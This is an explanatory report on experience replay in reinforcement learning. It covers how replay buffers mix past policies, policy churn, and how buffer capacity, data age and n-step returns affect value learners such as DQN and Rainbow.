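# Experience replay as a mixture of an agent's past policies

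## What is a replay buffer, and whose behaviour does it record?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In experience replay, the agent saves the steps it takes in a replay buffer and trains on them later, often several times. Because the agent's behaviour changes as it trains, a large buffer records the behaviour of many earlier versions of the agent, and most of the data used in any single update comes from those versions.

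### States, actions and values

At each step, the agent observes a state, s, which describes its situation (in a video game, the last few screens), and picks an action, a. It then receives a reward, r, which is a single number, and observes the next state, s′. The four items (s, a, r, s′) make up one transition. An episode is a sequence of transitions from a starting point to an end, such as the loss of a game. The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

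The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after r₁ counts for about 37 percent as much as it would at r₁'s step.

An action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. The same move can be worth a lot to an agent that plays well afterwards and very little to one that blunders on the next turn, so an action value is always defined for a specific policy.

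A value learner estimates these numbers and acts on the estimates. It keeps them in a table if there are few states and in a neural network if there are many. Learning consists of moving the estimate Q(s,a) a little towards a target, and the choice of target is where methods differ. One-step Q-learning uses

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. Sarsa, which the online notes *Temporal-Difference Learning* present as an on-policy method (a term explained below), uses

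r + γ Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the agent went on to take in s′. Both targets contain one observed reward and, for the rest of the future, the learner's own current estimate. This use of an estimate to train an estimate is bootstrapping. If s′ ends the episode there is no future left to estimate, and the target is r alone.

Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action the learner currently rates highest. Sarsa uses the action the acting policy chose, even if it was a random experiment or a mistake. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and in the next state the learner rates "left" at 10 and "right" at 2. If the agent went right, the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

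### Behaviour policy and target policy

The behaviour policy generates the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the agent is learning. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Sarsa, run on fresh experience, is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy even without a buffer, because it learns the value of always taking the top-rated action, while the agent gathering the data has to try other actions too. The agent often gathers data with an ε-greedy policy, which takes the top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε.

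The Q-learning target for an old transition doesn't depend on the policy that chose a. It uses the stored r and s′, which the environment produced in response to s and a, and computes the rest from the current estimates. The Sarsa target also needs a′, and a stored a′ was chosen by an old policy, so a learner that replays it is partly estimating how well that old policy would have done. Q-learning targets also depend on the old policy when they add up several stored rewards before bootstrapping, as n-step returns do.

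Even one-step Q-learning assumes that the environment still responds to s and a as it did when the agent saved the transition. It also assumes that the recorded action is the one the environment received, which may be false if a supervisor overrode the agent's choice.

### The loop that fills and empties the buffer

The design that most later systems copied comes from the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out its training as a loop:

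1. The agent looks at the current state and acts, choosing ε-greedily from its current estimates.
2. It stores the resulting transition (s, a, r, s′) in the buffer.
3. It draws a batch of stored transitions at random, each with equal probability. DQN drew 32.
4. It computes the Q-learning target for every transition in the batch and adjusts the network's weights by one gradient step, so that the estimates move towards the targets.
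5. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one.

Step 4 changes the estimates, which changes the policy that acts when the loop returns to step 1. A policy version is the policy after a given number of these updates. Each update creates a new version, and the buffer still holds records of what earlier versions did.

The buffer also records the random actions these policies took to explore. DQN's ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and then stayed there, so the earliest data came from an agent acting almost entirely at random. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) points out that a buffer of N transitions from an ε-greedy agent contains about εN random actions, so a million transitions collected after ε reached 0.1 would include about 100,000.

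The four stored items do not include the version of the policy that chose the action, the value of ε at the time, or the probability of choosing that action. One-step Q-learning does not need this information, and DQN did not store it.

### Why agents reuse old experience

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) described the technique under its current name, experience replay. Learning methods at the time used each experience for one network update and then discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive to get. Replaying experiences also passes credit and blame faster along a chain of actions. Lin tested the idea in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent collected food while four enemies chased it. After each game, the agent replayed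 between 4 and 12 past games, drawn from the latest 100 with a strong preference for recent ones.

Lin recognised early on that replaying old experiences is "equivalent to sampling policies in the past", and he considered this a danger. If the agent used to make a bad move in some state but now makes a good one, replaying the bad move lowers the state's estimated value. His agents therefore skipped stored actions that their current policy would rarely choose.

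Lin's agents that learned the value of each state under the current policy were quite sensitive to this filter's cut-off. His Q-learners performed about the same whether he excluded actions with a probability below 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, though they did badly with no filter at all. Lin attributed this pattern to the network, in which an update for one state shifts the estimates for many others. In a table, replaying a bad action does Q-learning no harm, because the action's low value stays in its own cell. Lin added that experience replay requires the laws of the environment to change slowly or not at all, because otherwise past experience becomes irrelevant or even harmful.

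DQN dropped the filter and sampled uniformly from the buffer. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for replay. The first, which Lin had also given, is that each step of experience can be used in many updates. The second is that random draws from a large buffer break up runs of similar data. Consecutive screens of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order gets many near-copies of one example. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which proposed sampling some transitions more often than others, gives much the same two reasons, that replay reuses rare experience and that it mixes older data with newer.

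Third, mixing data from past policies can prevent a feedback loop that can arise when an agent trains only on its current behaviour. If its highest-rated move changes from left to right, nearly all its data shifts from the left side of the screen to the right, and its estimates may oscillate or diverge. In their DQN work, Mnih and colleagues write that with replay the behaviour distribution "is averaged over many of its previous states". Lin had tried to filter out older behaviour, but it was now part of the case for replay. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that replay requires off-policy learning, because the learner's current weights are not the ones that produced the data, and they give this as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

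Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) report in *Endpoint Replay* that widely used implementations of nearly every popular algorithm of this kind still keep only the most recent million transitions and sample from them uniformly.

Some language-model agents also learn from mixed buffers. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system whose buffer holds task attempts by successive saved copies of a language model, each working inside the version of the surrounding software that was current at the time. Its update rule compares the probability of an attempt under the present model with the probability under the copy that made it, so the system saves the latter with each attempt, which DQN did not do. If the buffer holds C attempts and every round adds s new ones, no attempt is more than C/s rounds old. According to the paper, the old policy therefore never differs greatly from the present one, but this follows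 only if each round changes the model little.

### Capacity, age and ratio

This report uses Fedus and colleagues' definitions of three quantities that describe how a buffer relates to the agent that fills it. Replay capacity is the number of transitions the buffer can hold. The age of a transition is the number of gradient updates since the agent generated it. The replay ratio, also called the update-to-data ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step.

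The three are tied together. In a full buffer that drops the oldest data first, a transition stays for as many steps as the capacity, and at every step the learner makes, on average, as many updates as the replay ratio. So

age of the oldest transition = replay capacity × replay ratio.

The standard DQN settings, from the 2015 version of the system, are a capacity of 1,000,000 transitions and one update every four steps. The replay ratio is therefore 0.25, and the oldest transition is 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 updates old. The buffer contains transitions from 250,000 policy versions, each of which acted for four steps. Under uniform sampling, the average transition in a batch is about 125,000 updates old. The newest thousand versions produced 0.4 percent of the buffer, and only about one in eight batches of 32 contains any of their transitions.

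Changing one setting moves the others, as these combinations from the grid that Fedus and colleagues worked out show:

| Replay capacity | Replay ratio | Age of the oldest transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 updates |
| 1,000,000 (DQN default) | 0.25 | 250,000 updates |
| 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 2,500,000 updates |
| 10,000,000 | 0.025 | 250,000 updates |

Enlarging only the buffer gives the agent more data, but also older data. To get more data of the same age, the agent has to take more steps between updates.

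The ratio of updates to steps varies far more in current practice than Panahi and colleagues' account of a common recipe suggests. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) cites one robot-control algorithm that makes 10 updates per step and another, built for many parallel simulations, that makes one update per 64 steps. With a million transitions stored, the oldest would be 10 million updates old in the first case and about 16,000 in the second.

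Papers use the term "replay ratio" in two senses. Fedus and colleagues use it for the number of updates per step. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) uses it for the average number of times the learner replays each transition. DQN makes 0.25 updates per step and samples 32 transitions per update, so its replay ratio is 0.25 in the first sense and 0.25 × 32 = 8 in the second. Korniak and colleagues call the second quantity replay volume. Here, "replay ratio" means updates per step and "replay volume" means transitions replayed per step. Confusing the two can lead to large errors. The 2021 paper found that the best replay ratio, in its sense, was usually equal to the batch size. With a batch size of 256, that would be a replay volume of 256, which corresponds to a replay ratio of 1.

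Each transition is sampled eight times on average, but the number varies by chance. Some are sampled fifteen times, and about one in 3,000 leaves the buffer without ever being used. A transition's age, counted in updates, doesn't directly measure how much the agent's behaviour has changed since the transition was stored. Over 250,000 updates, a beginner might become an expert, or a settled policy might barely change. What does a learner conclude from experience produced by a quarter of a million earlier versions of itself, when the stored transitions don't record which version was acting?

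## How different are the past policies held in one buffer?

Neighbouring versions of a deep value learner's policy often differ in which action they rank best in several percent of states. This difference soon grows more slowly as the versions get further apart, and much of it doesn't affect the score. A buffer's contents also depend on how often each version visited each state, so the mixture of policies differs from state to state.

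### Each version counts by its visits

Suppose version k of the policy supplied N_k of the buffer's transitions, spent a fraction d_k(s) of its steps in state s, and chose action a there with probability π_k(a|s), random exploration included. It visited s N_k d_k(s) times and is expected to have taken a on N_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) of those visits. Adding up over all versions gives the share of visits to s in which the buffer records a:

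share of a in s = Σ N_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) / Σ N_k d_k(s).

This is not a plain average of the policies. The weight of a version in s is the number of times it visited s, which may have little to do with how much data it supplied overall. An invented example with two versions makes the difference visible:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Whole buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
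| Share of steps spent in s | 2% | 8% | 4.4% |
| Visits to s | 12,000 | 32,000 | 44,000 |
| Times it went left in s | 10,800 | 8,000 | 18,800 |
| Share of left in s | 90% | 25% | 43% |

If each policy is weighted by its share of the transitions, the average probability of moving left at s would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64 percent. But version 1 supplied only 27 percent of the visits to s, despite supplying most of the data, so only about 43 percent of the moves recorded there are to the left. The two figures agree only if both versions visit s equally often or act alike there. In the extreme case, an agent has learned to avoid part of its world, and nearly all the buffer's data about that part comes from earlier versions that still went there.

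With the standard DQN settings, the sum has 250,000 terms and every N_k is 4. Most versions never visited s, so the formula is more useful for long stretches of training than for single versions.

The shares also don't show which actions were taken together. Suppose one version of the policy goes left at two junctions in a row, another goes right at both, and each supplies half the visits. Left then makes up 50 percent of the moves at each junction. A single policy that tossed a coin at each junction would produce the same shares, but it would go left and then right a quarter of the time, and the buffer contains no such path. This difference matters only for targets that span several steps, such as n-step returns.

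Very different histories can produce the same 43 percent. A single version of the agent may have chosen almost at random throughout, or an early version may always have gone left and a later one always right. The top-rated action may also have flipped back and forth every few updates, which is common.

### How fast the top-rated action changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a policy changes in a single gradient update. For two policies π and π′ and a state s, they took half the summed difference in action probabilities:

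W(π, π′|s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. W is 0 if the policies act identically in s and 1 if they have no action in common. For the two invented versions above it is 0.65, if left and right are the only moves. For greedy policies, which always take the top-rated action, W is 1 if that action has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so its average over states is the fraction of states with a new top-rated action.

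They applied this to two agents on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. One was DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN with the same buffer and batch sizes. The other, a variant of R2D2, has a network with memory, gathers data with 192 parallel actors and trains on 2,560 steps at a time. Both agents take their bootstrapping estimates from a target network, an older copy of the value network that they refresh only occasionally. One update after each refresh, when the copy and the current network were exactly one update apart, the researchers compared the two networks' top-rated actions on states sampled from the replay buffer.

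Each update changed the top-rated action in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 percent for R2D2. Late in training, after scores had settled, each update still changed it in about 5 percent of states, even in Pong, where the play was arguably optimal. Schaul and colleagues called this policy churn, since most of the change may be unnecessary. At roughly 10 percent per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its top-rated action about a million times in the average state.

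The greedy policy changes in 10 percent of states after about one update, far fewer than most practitioners expected. The researchers informally asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates this would take. Their median answer was 1,000, and the answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

### Why a single update changes so many states

All states share the network's weights, which is why, as Lin had noted, an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the size of the shift. If the learner trains on (s,a) with learning rate α, and δ is the target minus the current estimate, the estimate for some other pair (s̄,ā) moves by approximately

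α δ ∇Q(s̄,ā) · ∇Q(s,a).

Each gradient ∇Q lists how strongly an estimate responds to each weight. The dot product of two gradients is large when the two estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero for any two different cells of a table but rarely zero in a network, so updating one estimate in a network usually shifts others. Where two actions are almost tied, a tiny shift is enough to reverse their order.

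Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with identical effects | Offered the full set of 18 actions in every game, which adds duplicates | Little |
| Near-ties between actions | Used a learning rule that lowers the values of weaker actions | Large drop |
| Shifting data | Fixed the policy that generates the data after 50 million frames | Little |
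| Shifting targets | Also replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns | Little |
| Deep network | Froze every layer except the last | Large drop |

In a further experiment, every action was copied three times, and the switches still didn't concentrate among the copies. Most switches are therefore not between actions that have the same effect.

Their preferred explanation requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and noisy updates, for instance from small batches or large learning rates. They also studied the first condition in Catch, a toy game with a paddle and a falling ball. An exact, table-based method reached the optimal policy with a total policy change of 0.09. Of the differences between such methods and DQN, the use of a network was most closely associated with churn. However, a network alone doesn't seem to be enough. A classifier of handwritten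 digits changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training, which took between 1,000 and 10,000 updates.

### Churn as a source of varied data

Churn adds variety to an ε-greedy agent's greedy actions. Because the greedy policy keeps changing, the agent tries many different actions over time even if it never acts at random.

Schaul and colleagues turned random exploration off after the first 2 percent of DoubleDQN's training, and the agent still did well in many games. They then had it act with the target network, which changes only every 7,500 updates. This sometimes lowered scores even with random exploration on. Removing both sources of variety, random exploration and frequent network changes, made performance collapse in most games. R2D2 was less robust to the loss of random actions, which seemed to lower its performance in about half the games. It also goes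 through far fewer networks during training, on the order of ten thousand compared with ten million for DoubleDQN.

A small part of this churn is enough for exploration, though. DoubleDQN kept most of the benefit when a separate acting network copied the weights only about every 1,000 updates. A full buffer would then contain the behaviour of about 250 distinct greedy policies instead of 250,000. The number of policy versions in a buffer is therefore a poor measure of its useful variety.

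### Measurements since 2022

Tang and Berseth repeated the measurement with DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-style games, and compared networks up to 20 updates apart. The share of states with a different top-rated action rose to over 20 percent. TD3 and SAC, two algorithms for continuous control, churned less in simulated robot tasks. Tang and Berseth attribute this to the algorithms' separate networks for acting and for estimating values, and perhaps to smoother physics.

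They also argue that churn compounds, because shifted estimates enter the next targets and bias the next update. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch at every update and penalises the squared difference between the current and previous networks' estimates on that batch. CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores in MinAtar. Lowering the learning rate was less reliable. Halving it raised DoubleDQN's score from 15.1 to 19.3 in the game Asterix but cut TD3's from 4,059 to 2,775 in a walking task.

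Churn helps exploration, even though agents also do better with less of it. Tang and Berseth's DoubleDQN always chose at least 10 percent of its actions at random, so it had another source of variety. And in Schaul and colleagues' own experiments, the learning rule that widened the gaps between actions scored higher than ordinary Q-learning, with less churn and no random exploration.

How much a policy churns depends heavily on the algorithm. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a DQN descendant that combines several later improvements, and reports its churn per update at the end of training in one game, Phoenix:

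| Version of the agent | Churn per update | Gap between the two best actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.8% | 0.282 | 330,000 |
| Without Munchausen | 11.0% | 0.055 | 184,000 |
| Without IQN | 0.5% | 0.180 | 187,000 |

Munchausen adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's probability of choosing the action taken, and IQN learns the whole distribution of returns, where DQN learns only the average. Removing Munchausen shrinks the gap and triples churn, as the near-tie explanation predicts. Removing IQN also shrinks the gap, but churn almost disappears, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation. IQN uses randomly drawn points of the distribution, and this randomness may cause some of the switching. The two reduced agents also scored about the same, even though their churn differed twentyfold. These figures come from a single game, but they suggest that the 9 percent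 figure may not apply to other agents.

More recent work focuses on agents that learn a series of tasks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn grows as a network loses its ability to learn new things. The gradients for different inputs become more alike, so, by the formula above, each update has a larger effect on the network's outputs for other inputs. An adapted form of CHAIN outperformed related methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, addresses the same problem by adding a fixed pathway alongside the one that learns. If churn grows over a series of tasks, the policies in a buffer of constant size and age will differ more late in an agent's training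 than early on.

### Old data does not always come from a different policy

Many methods use age as a proxy for how much policies differ. Korniak and colleagues say a key motivation for favouring recent data is that newer transitions are more related to the current policy. The argument in *HarnessX* about its age limit relies on the same idea.

The measurements support this only for policies separated by few updates. For R2D2, the share of states with a different top-rated action rose quickly with the number of updates between two versions, then levelled off, in most games between 20 and 60 percent. Policies 100 updates apart generally didn't differ much more than policies 20 updates apart. If every update changed a random 6 percent of states and none ever changed back, the share would be 71 percent after 20 updates and nearly 100 percent after 100. Many of the changes must therefore be reversals,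 or repeated changes in the same states. Games also varied a lot. In DoubleDQN's runs of Gravitar the differences accumulated, while in Skiing a single update changed the top-rated action in almost as many states as a hundred updates did.

A policy can even alternate between two actions indefinitely. Schaul and colleagues construct a small problem in which the learner computes values exactly, with no network and no noise. In one state, the top-rated action is green after every odd step and blue after every even step. Data that is one step old therefore always comes from a policy that chooses a different action in that state than the present policy does, while data that is two steps old comes from one that chooses the same action.

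Other changes alter the actions but not the outcome. For example, the agent can press any direction without effect while its character is falling, and up-then-left may lead to the same place as left-then-up. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value as a given policy its null space, and suggest that much churn happens within it. The results in Catch are consistent with this. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the changes were concentrated in states where the choice of action didn't matter, and the critical choices changed less and less often.

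How much the policies differ also depends on the learning rate. In preliminary tests with an agent called IMPALA, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, and policy change fell to zero with it. Near the end of such a run, two policies a thousand updates apart are almost identical.

These comparisons cover intervals of up to 100 updates, whereas the average transition in a standard DQN batch is about 125,000 updates old. Over that many updates, the policy changes through learning as well as churn. Learning also changes d_k(s), which W leaves out because it compares two policies on the same set of states. If an early version of an agent loses within seconds and a later one survives for minutes, most of the later one's data will come from states the early one never reached. A single changed action can have the same effect if it determines which door the agent goes through.

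In one recent test on a language model, age was also a poor guide to how useful old data is. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts stored answers by age and by residual, which is the log-probability the current model gives an answer minus a fixed target. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose with the age of the replayed answers when their residuals were high, and fell with age when their residuals were low. High-residual answers more than 16 versions old gave a mean score of 45.2, slightly above the 44.5 from a mix balanced by age. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) directly measures how far the policy has moved on each stored group of answers, and uses that measurement to admit or reject the group.

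## Does a value learner gain more from a larger buffer or from newer data?

Enlarging a buffer at a constant replay ratio also makes its data older. In 2020 experiments on Atari games, an improved version of DQN scored much higher with ten times the capacity, despite the older data, while plain DQN gained nothing. The difference depended on n-step returns, which are also the reason old behaviour affects the improved agent's value estimates.

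### Varying capacity and age separately

Fedus and colleagues ran the 2020 experiments with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Their implementation has four: 3-step returns, prioritized replay (which samples transitions with large errors more often), C51 (which learns the whole distribution of returns), and a newer optimiser, Adam. They trained it three times on each of 14 Atari games, including some in which rewards are very rare.

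They crossed five replay capacities with four ages for the oldest transition in the buffer, and skipped two combinations that would have needed too many environment steps. The table gives the median change in score across the games, relative to Rainbow's default of 1,000,000 transitions and 250,000 updates:

| Replay capacity | Oldest transition 25,000,000 updates old | 2,500,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 |
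|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −74.9% | −78.1% | −70.0% | −31.9% |
| 316,000 | −76.6% | −73.9% | −57.4% | +12.4% |
| 1,000,000 | −77.4% | −56.8% | 0 (default) | +16.9% |
| 3,160,000 | −72.1% | −16.7% | +13.0% | not run |
| 10,000,000 | −54.6% | +28.7% | +18.3% | not run |

At a capacity of one million, the change ranges from −77.4 percent with the oldest data to +16.9 percent with the newest. When the oldest transition is 250,000 updates old, the change ranges from −70.0 percent with the smallest buffer to +18.3 percent with the largest. Fedus and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more capacity and, in general, with newer data. They resampled the training runs to estimate the noise and found standard deviations of up to 6.5 points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

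### Newer data came with more experience

Every agent in the grid made the same number of gradient updates, with the same batch size. An agent therefore had to take more steps between updates to make its oldest transition younger without shrinking the buffer. At a capacity of one million, the replay ratio falls from 25 updates per step with the oldest data to 0.025 with the newest. The agent with the newest data took a thousand times as many steps as the one with the oldest, and ten times as many as the default agent.

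Enlarging the buffer while holding the age of the oldest transition constant also makes the agent play more. When the oldest transition was 250,000 updates old, the agent with the largest buffer had played a hundred times as much as the one with the smallest. Both trends may therefore partly reflect how much the agents played rather than what their buffers held. Fedus and colleagues mention that the amount of play varied and show that scores generally rose as the replay ratio fell.

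Agents with the same replay ratio made the same number of updates and took the same number of steps, so they differ only in how much of their past they kept. These cells lie on diagonals of the grid. Here they are rearranged for three of the capacities:

| Replay ratio | Capacity 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −78.1% | −77.4% | not run |
| 2.5 | −70.0% | −56.8% | −54.6% |
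| 0.25 | −31.9% | 0 (default) | +28.7% |
| 0.025 | not run | +16.9% | +18.3% |

In every row the larger buffer did at least as well, despite its older data, and the two intermediate capacities fit this pattern. The effect is large at the default ratio of 0.25 and within the noise at 0.025. For Rainbow, the results favour a larger buffer over a newer one when the amount of play is equal. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of newer data, because newer data always came with either more play or a smaller buffer. If steps are quick to collect, as in a fast simulator, taking more of them per update is worthwhile whether the benefit comes from newer data or from more play.

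Newer data generally helped, with one exception at a capacity of ten million transitions, where cutting the age of the oldest transition from 2,500,000 to 250,000 updates lowered the improvement from 28.7 to 18.3 percent. Fedus and colleagues traced the drop to two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, while most of the others improved. Rewards in both games are rare and hard to find, and agents that sampled only from recent policies didn't seem to find them. Lack of experience can't explain this, because the agent with the newer data played ten times as much.

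Part of the reason may be how often the agent replays each transition. With batches of 32 and uniform sampling, the agent with the older buffer would replay each transition eight times on average, as DQN does. The agent with the newer buffer would replay each one 0.8 times on average, and 45 percent of transitions would leave the buffer unused, perhaps including a rare success. Prioritized replay makes such a loss less likely, but Rainbow still has far fewer updates to learn from the success.

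### Only n-step returns made extra capacity useful

Fedus and colleagues then gave plain DQN ten times its usual capacity:

| Agent | Change in score, same replay ratio | Change in score, same age of oldest transition |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| Rainbow | +28.7% | +18.3% |

In the right-hand column, DQN also took ten times as many steps per update, and still didn't improve.

To find out which of Rainbow's four additions made the difference, the researchers added them to DQN one at a time, then removed them from Rainbow one at a time. This time they used 20 games, and they again raised the buffer's capacity from one million to ten million at a constant replay ratio. Each figure below compares an agent with the same agent using the smaller buffer, so it doesn't show which agent scored highest.

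| Component | Gain from the larger buffer: DQN with it added | Gain from the larger buffer: Rainbow with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-step returns | +24.8% | −2.3% |
| Prioritized replay | +1.5% | +17.3% |
| Adam | −0.6% | +27.0% |
| C51 | −3.0% | +26.6% |

Adding 3-step returns was the only change that let DQN benefit from the larger buffer, and removing them was the only change that stopped Rainbow from benefiting. Prioritized replay made little difference, although it might be expected to help find useful experience in a larger buffer. The researchers also varied the capacity while keeping the age of the oldest transition fixed at 250,000 updates. Again, DQN improved as the buffer grew only when it used 3-step returns.

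### How an n-step return lets old behaviour into the estimate

An n-step return adds up n stored rewards before it uses the learner's own estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′),

where sₙ is the state the agent reached after n steps. This is a target for the value of the first action. However, the rewards from r₂ onwards also depend on the n − 1 actions that followed, and an old version of the policy chose those, sometimes at random. A 3-step return therefore contains two old choices. Some algorithms correct for this, but Rainbow doesn't, so its n-step returns are "uncorrected".

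In a hypothetical example, an action earns 0 and leads to a second state, where the best action earns 10 and ends the episode. About 40 percent of the time, old versions of the policy instead took an action there that earned 0 and also ended the episode. The learner now correctly values the best action at 10, and γ is 0.9.

| Stored action in the second state | Share of the data | One-step target | Two-step target |
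|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 60% | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Worthless action | 40% | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | | 9 | 5.4 |

A learner that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets. With two-step returns, it values the first action at 5.4, which is correctly the average return that the old policies got after taking it. An agent that now acts correctly in the second state would get 9. If the first state also offered a safe exit worth 7, the two-step learner would take it, while the one-step learner would go on to the second state.

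This mistake can last a long time. Once the two-step learner prefers the exit, it reaches the second state only when it explores, so the buffer gains few new records of good play there to outweigh the old ones.

More training on the same data doesn't remove the bias. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) notes that ordinary n-step learning does not converge to the correct action value. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) proves a lower bound on how far its value falls short of that of a method that evaluates whole sequences of actions. The main term is

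δ / (1 − γⁿ),

where δ measures how far the stored n-step sequences are from optimal. The division reflects bootstrapping, because each target rests on a later estimate with a shortfall of its own. At γ = 0.99 and n = 3, the result is about 34 times δ.

Panahi and colleagues say the bias is probably pessimistic, since older policies were probably worse. The current policy might collect more reward on the way to the same later state, or get there in fewer steps. They suggest this is one reason DQN-family agents use only small values of n, such as 3 or 5, if they use n-step returns at all. *SACn* (2025) also describes Rainbow's small n as a way to limit the problem.

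The bias also depends on which actions have changed. The measurements of policy churn suggested that policies often differ in states where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. In those states, a stored action leads to the same return as the current policy's action would. A buffer filled by very different policies can therefore still give fairly accurate n-step returns.

### Why n-step returns help despite the bias

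A larger buffer at the same replay ratio should make this bias worse, so it is odd that n-step returns allow the learner to benefit from the larger buffer. Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations.

One possible reason n-step returns help DQN benefit from a larger buffer is stability. Value estimates can diverge when an agent combines neural networks, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a problem known as the deadly triad. An n-step return multiplies the learner's own estimate by γⁿ instead of γ, so errors in that estimate have less weight, which might offset the added risk from older data. To test this, the researchers gave DQN a one-step target with the same smaller factor, r + γⁿ max Q(s′,a′). DQN still didn't benefit from more capacity, so the smaller factor isn't enough.

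A larger buffer may also help when targets have high variance. An n-step return includes more chance events than a one-step target, so it varies more. If the policy is changing quickly, the contents of a small buffer change quickly too, which may hurt a learner with noisy targets more. The contents of a larger buffer would change more gradually.

To test this idea, they made the Atari games less random by turning off "sticky actions", which sometimes make the game repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This reduced the gain from a larger buffer, and the reduction grew as n rose from 1 to 7, as the explanation predicts. But agents with n-step returns still gained from the larger buffer without sticky actions, so variance explains only part of the effect.

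The choice of target also depends on the learner's own errors. Suppose that the learner in the invented example still rates every action in the second state at 0. The one-step target is then 0, while the two-step target still averages 5.4, much closer to the true 9. A bad estimate can therefore bias the one-step target more than old behaviour biases the n-step return. This helps explain why n-step returns can be useful, but not why they become more useful as the buffer grows.

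Fedus and colleagues also tried an extreme case, offline learning, in which an agent trains only on data that another agent collected. For each game, they trained two new agents, one based on DQN and one on C51, on all 200 million frames from a DQN agent's training. The new agents could not play, so they could not correct their estimates with fresh experience. For both agents, n-step targets did better than one-step targets at every n above 1 that the researchers tried, and n = 3 did well.

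Later work on offline learning supports this. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares an offline algorithm with and without n-step returns. On many of its difficult tasks, the n-step version gained more from additional data and reached higher final performance.

### Small problems in which large buffers did harm

Zhang and Sutton (2017) had already found, in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, that a large buffer can seriously harm learning. They ran Q-learning with one-step targets on three problems: finding a goal in a grid of cells, landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and playing the Atari game Pong with the console's memory, instead of the screen, as the state. Their agents made one update per step, with a batch of ten transitions, and had buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 transitions.

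In the grid world, an agent that stored its values in a table did best with a buffer of 100 and learned more slowly as the capacity rose to 100,000. With a buffer of a million, it learned faster than with 100,000 but still more slowly than with 100. Neural networks needed more varied data. In the grid world, the network with a buffer of 100 learned nothing, the one with 10,000 learned fast, and those with 100,000 or more never found the best route. In Lunar Lander, a buffer of 1,000 worked best, and the agents with the two largest buffers failed to solve the task. The results in Pong resembled those in the grid world.

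Zhang and Sutton blame delay. If a full buffer holds m transitions, the chance that the agent replays a new one within k random draws is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

An agent that samples ten transitions per step makes 10,000 draws in 1,000 steps. Over those steps, a new transition has a 63 percent chance of being drawn at least once from a buffer of 10,000, but only a 1 percent chance from a buffer of a million. In a large buffer, an important discovery may therefore go unused for a long time, while the agent keeps collecting data as if it had never made it.

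Their remedy was to put the latest transition into every batch and draw the other nine at random as before. This greatly reduced the harm from large buffers in the grid world and Lunar Lander but did little in Pong. In the grid world, agents that stored their values in a table now learned fastest with large buffers. Nine-tenths of each batch was still as old as before, so in these cases the harm had come mainly from a shortage of new data, not from the old data itself.

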